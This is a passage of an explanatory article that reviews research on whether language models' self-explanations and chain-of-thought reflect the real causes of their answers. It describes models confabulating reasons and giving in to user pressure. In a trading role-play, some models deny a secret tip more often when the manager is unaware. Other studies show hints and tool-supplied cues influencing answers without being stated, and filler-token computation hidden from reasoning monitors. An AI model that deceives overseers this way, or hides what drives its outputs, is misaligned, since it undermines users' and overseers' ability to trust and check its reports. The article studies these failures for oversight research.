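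Something similar may happen when a model makes a close hiring decision. If random sampling produces the less likely "yes" and a recruiter asks why, the model will probably make a good case for advancing the candidate. Claude Opus 4.1 invented reasons for the forced words in Lindsey's experiment, which were no more the model's choice than this "yes" would be.

A model can invent facts as well as reasons to support an answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models that wrote out their reasoning before answering questions with two possible answers. On most tasks, the researchers could predict the final answer well from the activations just before the reasoning began. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about sport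 was plausible. It stated a true premise and answered correctly when the researchers left its activations alone. When they pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

In other cases, the models' premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. The experiment shows that fluent reasoning can accompany an answer without mentioning the researchers' intervention that caused it. It does not prove that the model reached an answer first and then generated support for it, because the intervention continued throughout the reasoning and may have distorted the premises directly.

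*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick with an earlier answer that it can see, but that most of this tendency disappeared when researchers told it the same answer came from another model of similar size. A model may therefore defend a decision more firmly when asked "Why did you reject this candidate?" than when asked "Why might a system have rejected this candidate?"

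### How the question shapes the answer

A model can also explain an output it never produced, if the user's question describes one. The apologies that AI Weirdness collected, such as those for the giraffe chief executive and the badly timed radishes, all followed a user's false account of earlier advice. In another new chat, the user complained that ChatGPT had called three beans a good price for a cow, and asked how it had determined the value. ChatGPT apologised and wrote that the deal had lacked support from "conventional livestock market values". It also suggested that it might have had a subconscious bias towards stories in which bad deals turn out well.

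The sources of this explanation are easy to identify. The prompt supplied the deal and asked for an apology and an account of the reasoning, and the training text supplied "Jack and the Beanstalk" and the style of a business apology. A generous reader could say that ChatGPT was playing along with a joke, but that wouldn't apply to the ordinary-looking complaint about the radishes.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly gave conflicting explanations after the social network X briefly suspended its account on August 11, 2025. According to Agence France-Presse's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), carried by Dawn, Grok told some users that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. It told others that the cause was technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, or incorrect answers that users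 had flagged. It told the agency's reporter that a July update had loosened its filters, that its blunter replies had then triggered flags for hate speech, and that "Musk and xAI are censoring me". Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers.

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok didn't know why it had happened. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, and X never published a full account, so one of Grok's explanations may be partly right. But X suspended the account, so Grok's processing could not contain the reason unless it was in the context, for example from a search. Grok's explanations match what a reader of news about Grok might have guessed. Some are compatible, but they cannot all be right, and a user who saw only one could not tell that there were others.

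Even a neutral request can make a model's explanations more convincing but less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Prompts that guided the models with rationales produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people would point to, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often.

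Training may contribute to this. In preference training, people choose between explanations by judging how plausible they are, so an agreeable and convincing reason can be rewarded whether or not it is true. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how often models give in to a user. Each model chose the better of two responses, and the user then described that choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. The median rate of giving in across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu did not compare models with and without preference training, so the study does not establish whether that training causes the behavior.

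### A tool that did nothing

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether a change of wording can alter a model's report about a situation that is still going on. The test, run in March 2026, used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It assumes that a faithful report should stay the same when the surrounding language changes but the situation does not.

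Each model had to submit data to a checking system that rejected every attempt with a new requirement. The model was not told that the task was impossible. With every tool call, it had to describe its state in words and rate its discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In half of the main runs, the model could also call a second tool, described as clearing its internal caches and returning it to a neutral state. This tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, the second tool reported that the system was operational. Each model did ten runs with each version of the second tool, and there were about 4,000 tool calls in all.

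After a model used the "reset" tool, its discomfort rating fell by an average of 1.17 points at the next call (95% confidence interval: 0.95 to 1.39). No run succeeded at the task.

| Model | Drop after the "reset" tool | Drop after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.52 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 1.38 | 0.57 |

The gap for GPT-5.1 was not statistically significant, perhaps because its ratings were low to begin with. The comparison may also be flawed. Models were told in the reset tool's description to use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain", so they may have called it when their ratings were at a peak and would have fallen anyway. Szeider answers that models also chose when to call the neutral tool, but the neutral tool's description had no instruction to use it at such moments. The ratings over whole sessions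 are better evidence because they don't depend on when a model called a tool. Grok 4's average rose by 1.26 points between the early and late parts of a session with the reset tool, and by 2.78 with the neutral one. The other three models' ratings also rose less with the reset tool, though for Gemini the difference was small.

In further runs, Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral. The description alone produced a drop of 1.29 points. Szeider then told the models to treat such language as cosmetic and to rate only their progress on the task. Gemini and Grok still reported relief, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge.

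Szeider compares the result to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may be reporting a real change, and the tool's description may likewise have changed something in the models' processing that they reported accurately. Whether or not it did, the ratings didn't reflect how the task was going. The experiment tested reports about a state, not reasons for an output. It still matters for a recruiter's question, because a request that mentions "concerns about experience" puts a suggestion into the context much as the tool's description did.

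### People who explain choices they did not make

People also give reasons that cannot be the real ones, and Wu recounts two classic experiments that show this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by pointing to differences between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the pictures. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many went on to justify a choice they had not made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

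Wu repeated the swap with AI-written text. Fifty people picked the better of two responses and then, on some trials, had to justify their choice on a page that presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications written after unnoticed swaps were as long as justifications of real choices and took as long to write.

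People and models both find reasons that suit the choice they are shown, and a reader can't tell these reasons from real ones. The parallel does not extend to memory. Some of Wu's participants did not report a swap but gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen, so they had retained something of that choice even though the page contradicted it.

A model can remember an event better than a person can while the conversation is still in its context. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the opposite response, with their original reasoning still in the conversation, nine of them accepted the false claim in no more than 1.5% of trials. When Wu reran the test with only the choice left in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted the false claim significantly more often, though six still accepted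 it almost never.

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were present when they made their choices and had some memory of them. A model has no comparable memory once the conversation is gone. Asking the September model about the March rejection is more like asking a new employee why a predecessor who left no notes turned someone down.

### Confabulation and lying

Confabulation is a sincere-sounding account that someone makes up without access to the facts it reports. The term comes from the study of patients with certain brain injuries, who give coherent, confident, but false explanations. As *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses, these patients aren't lying, because they believe what they say. A liar has the relevant information, or thinks so, and says something else to mislead.

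Whether a model believes anything is disputed, so Shkolnikov uses a definition of deceit that researchers can partly test. A system deceives when its output misrepresents information it has and it produces that output to mislead and to achieve some objective. A false output alone is not enough. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a program makes an illegal trade and a second decides whether it admits to the trade. A quarter of the time, the program will trade and deny it. The record will look like a cover-up, even though nothing in the program favoured misleading anyone.

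Random sampling can have a similar effect in real models. Shkolnikov showed models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. Some replies were false even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability. In the minority of test cases where the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one reply in five was false.

Shkolnikov tested for something closer to lying by varying what the listener knew. Each model played a trading system that had used a secret tip and had to tell its manager whether it had received one. In one version the manager already knew about the tip, so a denial could not mislead her. Gemma and Qwen both leaned more towards denial when she did not know. The difference was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A model that merely lacked the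 facts would have little reason to adjust its answer to the manager's knowledge. Shkolnikov still does not conclude that the models had a deceptive aim of their own, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it.

The evidence in that experiment came from comparing versions of the prompt. A single reply would not have been enough to identify the cause, because a confabulated denial, an unlucky random sample and a calculated lie can all produce the same word, "no". Asking the model which it was only produces another reply with the same ambiguity. *Beyond Bullshit*, a philosophical paper on chatbot apologies, quotes ChatGPT giving reasons for a policy and then, under questioning, admitting that it had no insight into the policy and should not have made those claims. The admission was probably correct, but ChatGPT also admits to errors it never made.

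When an explanation leaves out the real cause, it is also hard to tell whether that cause influenced the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that an expert had settled on a particular wrong option. This made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Asked "Why did you choose (X)? Because", three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The explanations would look the same whether the models composed them without drawing on the expert's opinion or were influenced by it without mentioning it.

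Eftekharizadeh therefore searched the models' activations for signs that they were using the expert's opinion when they explained their answers. In the most promising case, altering a pattern that encoded the expert's choice affected the model's computation of the explanation. But altering a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about that choice, had 61 to 76% as large an effect. The fourth model passed one of the tests, though the alterations being compared differed in size. Even with full access to the weights and inputs, and with the cause known, the experiments could not establish whether the models were still using that cause when they explained their answers.

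## How well self-explanations match behaviour in tests

Most researchers who test self-explanations compare what an explanation implies about the model with something they can observe, usually the model's answers to slightly different inputs. They don't try to trace how the model produced the explanation. If a hiring model attributes a rejection to too little experience, adding experience to the CV should help the candidate more than closing a gap in employment.

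### Edits that the model proposes

In the simplest test, a model classifies a text, for example a film review as positive or negative, then tries to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible. Researchers feed the edited text back to the model, and the edit counts as faithful if the answer flips. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* used this test in September 2026 on ten open models from two families, the largest with more than 70 billion weights.

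Larger models flipped their own answers more often, and the flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. They also tended to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

If a model's edit to an input flips its answer, that is only limited evidence that the model can correctly explain its original answer. Changing "hate" to "love" turns most bad reviews into good ones for any competent reader, so larger models may be better at writing such edits without explaining their own answers any more accurately. The edit may also change something other than what caused the original answer. If a hiring model rejected someone because of an employment gap, adding ten years of senior experience could still turn the "no" into a "yes", so the explanation "too little experience" would pass the test despite being wrong.

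If blanking out the word a model named as most important doesn't change its answer, the model's explanation may still be right. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) reports a test in which two sizes of an open model, Tulu-2, judged whether social media posts were positive or negative and named the one word that mattered most. Blanking out that word changed the answer only 12 to 14% of the time. But when each word was blanked out in turn, even the most influential one changed the answer in only 34% of posts for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. So for most posts, blanking out any single word probably wouldn't have changed the answer.

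### Predicting the model's next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. They wanted a test that would stay useful as models improve, unlike older tests that plant a misleading hint and check whether the model admits to using it.

The test uses two models. The reference model answers a question, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a second, similar question. A predictor model sees both questions and the reference model's first answer, and predicts how the reference model will answer the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The reference model then answers the second question, which shows whether the predictions were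 right.

The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The improvement is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, which gives an NSG of 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made the predictions worse.

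Mayne and colleagues took both questions in each pair from real data instead of editing one question to make the other. They used seven datasets on subjects including heart disease, employees leaving their jobs, income and moral dilemmas, with 1,000 pairs from each. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two attributes, such as a patient's age group and type of chest pain. They tested 18 reference models, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors.

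All 18 models had a positive NSG, ranging from 11.0% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The score rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%. Size may therefore matter more for writing a working edit than for giving reasons that help an observer.

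The result also depends on the observer, because explanations help less when the observer already predicts well without them. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from 79.4% to 84.2%. The same formula gives an NSG of 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini.

When the reference model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a different one in 17 to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12 to 20% with it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from convincing the predictor that the model will keep its answer, which a persuasive explanation could do without being faithful.

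### The model's own explanation against another model's

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would work as well as a model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Family of the reference model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
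|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the difference was statistically significant in each. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time in the job, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second question, the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer from its own explanation, but none did from Claude's.

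Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The comparison supports this, but the advantage is small. Substitute explanations from other models produced between 88% and 95% of the gain in prediction, so another capable model that sees the same question and answer can supply most of what makes an explanation useful.

The rest of the advantage could come from the model's activations, from reasoning text it wrote before answering, or from general habits encoded in its weights. The Gemma 3 models still had an advantage without writing any reasoning text, so such text cannot be the only source. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so only some of the explanations were post-hoc.

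### Explanations that misled every predictor

In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading". The rate was highest for the smallest models, at 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

One test question concerned a car that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the four women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Following its stated principle would have meant continuing both times. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

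The researchers collected only one answer to each question, so a reversal like this could be due to chance in sampling, although that is less likely when two models show the same reversal. The 5 to 15% includes every case in which all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it, so it may overstate how often explanations misled them.

Explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so an observer would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

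The income questions gave little sign that models hide socially awkward reasons. Misleading explanations were no more common when the two people in a pair differed in race, sex or age, but were more common when they differed in education or occupation. This is only mildly reassuring for users of hiring tools, because a small bias, like the religious one in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, reverses few decisions and would hardly show up in this measure.

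Explanations improved predictions by 11.9 percentage points when the model's stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low, so stated confidence gave some indication of how useful an explanation was. But high-confidence answers were not correct more often than low-confidence ones.

### Less favourable results

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as whether listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 refer to the same camera. The researchers tested three models on ten datasets, using three kinds of prompt. In each prompt, the model had to give its answer, a score for how much each field or word had contributed, and an altered pair of records that would reverse the answer.

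The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and they agreed poorly with the evidence from changing the records. Methods that reran the model on many altered records, without relying on its own account, were significantly more trustworthy but prohibitively expensive. The researchers then used the self-explanations only to decide which alterations to try first, which came close to the quality of the expensive methods at as little as a tenth of the cost. Self-explanations can therefore help in choosing what to test even when they are poor evidence of the cause.

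*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Randl and colleagues, among others, for the finding that post-hoc explanations often draw on different parts of the input from those that determined the answer.

These results are compatible with the positive case because Mayne and colleagues test whether a prose explanation is better than none, while Teofili and colleagues test whether the model can score every factor correctly. An explanation that usually gets the main factor right could remove a third of a predictor's errors and still be badly wrong about the other factors.

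### Whether the same words influenced both texts

Admoni and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch across more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models. They used feature attribution, which scores each word of the input by how much it contributed to a piece of output. They scored the words once for the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and once for its explanation, then compared the two rankings.

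The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *m* is the number of words and *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. If an input has four words and the rankings from the answer and the explanation differ only in the order of the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite ones give −1 and unrelated ones average 0.

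Measured with LIME, a method of hiding words to see how the output's probability changes, the average correlation on the four question sets was between 0.11 and 0.22, and it was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. People who read a small sample of the explanations still rated their plausibility at 2.92 out of 3 on average.

The correlations rose to between 0.39 and 0.46 with a second attribution method, which estimates how sensitive the output is to each word. When both methods were used to score five explanations of the same answer, they gave the same explanation the highest score about 20% of the time, no more often than chance. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of method as much as the explanation.

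Even a high score would not show that the explanation is true. The words "career break" might strongly influence a hiring model's "no" and influence its explanation just as strongly, by making the model avoid the subject and write about experience instead. The two rankings would then match even though the explanation left out the cause.

### Comparing the explanation with activations

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) object in *NeuroFaith* that such tests ignore what the model's internal states represent. Their method takes the concepts an explanation mentions and looks for them in the activations that produced the answer. The score is the share of those concepts found to be important in those activations.

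The researchers first used questions that need two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The model has to identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country, Sweden. After the model answered, it explained its answer, and a second model extracted the director's name from the explanation. The researchers then used a technique that turns activations into words to check whether the same name appeared at any of the places where earlier research had found this step. An explanation that named the wrong director still counted as faithful if that name appeared in the activations at one of those places.

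Across the four models, 48 to 69% of explanations passed when the answer was correct, and 33 to 60% passed when it was wrong. The models got at most 22% of the questions right.

To test explanations of text classifications, Bhan and colleagues removed a concept's pattern from the model's activations and checked whether the probability of its answer changed. For correct answers, Gemma-2-9B's explanations scored 96% on news articles but 56% on legal texts, so a score on one task is weak evidence about another.

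NeuroFaith comes closest to examining the process itself, but finding Bergman in the activations does not prove that the model used Bergman to reach Sweden, since it may have linked the film directly to the country. The score also covers only what the explanation mentions, so a hiring model that relied on both experience and an employment gap but mentioned only experience would get full marks. The method requires access to the weights, knowledge of where to look and, for classification, labelled examples of every concept. An employer that rents a model from a supplier will usually have none of these.

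### Whether training makes explanations more faithful

Three groups have tried to train models to explain themselves more faithfully, and all three raised the models' scores on tests of faithfulness. The gains carried over to new questions better than to new kinds of test.

Doi and colleagues trained the Tulu-2 models using explanations based on the single most influential word. On the social media posts, the share of faithful one-word explanations from the larger model rose from 14.0% to 25.5%, and the share of its proposed edits that flipped the answer rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. But its edits became less successful on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

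Improvements carried over reliably to tasks outside the training only when the explanation was a list of words, and even then they were only a few percentage points. Models trained to list important words also became better at proposing edits, which suggests they had learned more than a fixed form of reply. However, Doi and colleagues scored both skills by whether a change to the text flipped the answer.

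*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanations mention a factor exactly when it affects the answer. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model says that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention the new word because it changed the answer, and should leave it out if it had not. The score is the correlation between a factor's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, which is 1 if they always go together and 0 if they are unrelated.

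Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were first trained to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Both learned this fairly well, but when they explained their answers, they still tended to write that the word had made no difference. Rewarding the explanations worked better. For inserted words, the correlation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, it reached 0.66 and 0.61. However, the paper prints these same two figures for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a mistake.

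The gains extended to question sets the models had not seen in training. But training on inserted words hardly helped with inserted opinions. Llama reached 0.18 and Qwen showed no such effect, and training on opinions did not help either model with words. Cheah and colleagues labelled insertions as influential or not only once, using the original model, and did not update the labels as the model changed, so some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from more honest explanations.

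Admoni and colleagues trained the Llama models on pairs of explanations to prefer the one whose attribution scores more closely matched the answer's. They report a 13% improvement for the larger model on one question set, but the correlation rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. New question sets also showed improvements of about 10 to 14%, but these largely disappeared when the researchers measured them with a different attribution method. If training had made the models generally better at reporting causes, some of the gain should have shown up with that method too.

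Training also creates a new version of the model, which may explain its own decisions better without explaining the earlier version's any better. When Admoni and colleagues had the trained model explain the untrained model's answers on new question sets, the gains were smaller and some scores fell.

### Objections to the tests

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models. Most of these tests change the input and observe the output, which makes sense only if the model behaves consistently and similar inputs lead to similar decisions for similar reasons. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, and even removing a comma can change its answer. A changed answer may therefore have nothing to do with the factor under test.

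Their other objections concern the edits. A model may ignore the text and answer from general knowledge, and still label a review as negative after someone has removed every negative word. Edited text can also look unnatural and cause a refusal, or contain patterns that the model exploits. Bhan and colleagues add that a model may base its new answer on some other part of the text, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edit caused it.

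Herrewijnen and colleagues set aside prediction-based tests in a footnote. Mayne and colleagues did not write their paper as a reply, but their experiments answer part of the criticism. To measure the effect of randomness, they ran two models many times and calculated how well an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer could have predicted its output. That observer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness thus accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's.

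When the prompt addressed Qwen3-32B in different roles, such as diagnosis assistant, physician or cardiologist, the NSG stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%, within the margin of error. The average is therefore stable across these roles, though a change as small as a comma could still change an individual decision. Using real records better addresses the worry about unnatural text, since creating the second question didn't require distorting a sentence.

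When a model answers from general knowledge, a test that removes words from the input may be working properly even if the answer doesn't change. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an explanation is suspect if removing the words it cites doesn't change the answer. That holds only when those words were the only sign of the factor the explanation names. If a CV shows a lack of experience in five places, deleting one of them may not change the answer even though inexperience was the reason for it. This remains a serious problem for tests that remove single words.

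### What the tests require

All of these tests require the original input and a working copy of the model that answered it. The researchers edit that input, compare it with a similar one or examine the activations it produces. Even the substitute explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues came from models that could read the whole question. Nobody could run any of these tests on the March rejection, because the company has neither the prompt nor the old model. The scores also don't measure how well a model explains a decision when it can't see what the decision was based on.

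Most of the scores also describe how a model tends to behave over many questions, and Mayne and colleagues say that theirs is an average. A model with an NSG of 34.7% can give one explanation that is entirely accurate and another, like the one about the pedestrians, that its next answer contradicts. The edit test and NeuroFaith can assess a single explanation, but only someone who can run the model again on the text in question can use them.

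## Reasoning text and agents' reports as substitutes for a log

Even without the March prompt and the old model, the company in the hiring case might still have text the model wrote at the time. A hiring tool could save the model's reasoning text along with the "no", though some providers release only a summary of that reasoning. A model working as an agent, carrying out a longer task by calling tools, usually also ends with a report on what it did.

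Full reasoning text is the strongest candidate to replace a missing log. The model writes it before the answer, so later questions cannot influence it. It can also affect the answer, which a post-hoc explanation cannot. But other parts of the context can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test for such unwritten influences by deliberately adding one. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, showing that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a model's output without the model mentioning it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a version of the test on 12 open models that write reasoning text.

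The model first answers a four-option multiple-choice question. Young then asks the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it. A second model then judges whether the reasoning text acknowledges relying on the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which it does.

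By Young's account, the best-known study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases it influenced and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young found a higher overall rate of 69.7% across 10,276 such cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

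The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to an answer key, but 53.9% of those that cited a professor. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the prompt included a statement that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, which is much the same cue a model gets when someone asks it to explain an old decision.

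These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the supplier may have updated the model. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% with this method and 68.3% with the main judge.

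*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithfulness, because this assumes that a model's internal computation can be neatly written out as a step-by-step narrative. If it can't, any written version has to leave something out, and may omit the hint even though the rest is accurate. This is a fair defence of the reasoning text as a whole, but it is little help to a rejected applicant who wants to know about the one factor that changed the answer.

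### Hints that arrive through a tool

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools, for example by searching a mailbox or opening a file. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared hints from these two sources in 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

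The models answered questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue revealed which side the user favoured, either through a plain summary of the user's views or through raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning text stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

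All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference, and least often when both conditions applied. An agent that fetches CVs from a database would come across an employment gap this way, as a raw detail in a tool's output.

Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning text recording the decision:

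unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

In a hypothetical case where half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the decision, the rate of unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. In the experiment, unstated adoption was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages, depending on the model.

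Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, in which case the model had no decision to report. Each question had only two sides, and the answers took the user's side in 43 to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had stayed noncommittal without the cue, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

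Asking models to be more open did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap in openness between cues in tool results and cues in user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in user messages.

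### Tasks that need written steps

When a prompt includes the hint "a professor believes the answer is C", a model can get to C in one step, so it has little need to write about the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that reasoning text is much more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for reasoning text.

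METR took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts and added a clue to the right answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from simple to complex. One was an email exchange containing a brainteaser about a donkey that eats three inches of pasta and leaves eight, with a remark that adding four to the solution gives the target. The model had to add three and eight to get 11, then add four to get 15.

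METR tested which clues needed written steps by asking the models to solve them without any reasoning text. It classed a clue as needing steps if a model then gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model had plausibly neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had a second model read the reasoning text, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. Across easy and hard clues, the second model caught 99.3% of the runs in which a clue was used, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue.

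The first result relies on a generous definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's made-up examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful under the generous definition because the written reasoning includes every step. Under the stricter rule that the model must mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The dream version might be enough for a monitor looking for suspicious calculations, but someone who asks where the answer came from would get a false reply.

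The detector's task was also narrower than an investigator's, since it only had to tell whether a model had used a clue or solved the problem. The models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use them.

Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether filler tokens, which give a model more computation but contain no working, improve its answers. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, though the researchers had to test that model in a way that may have skewed the result. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic but only 1 on multiplication, while GPT-5.2 gained 3 points on arithmetic and did slightly worse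 on multiplication. A task that required written steps in 2025 may therefore no longer require them.

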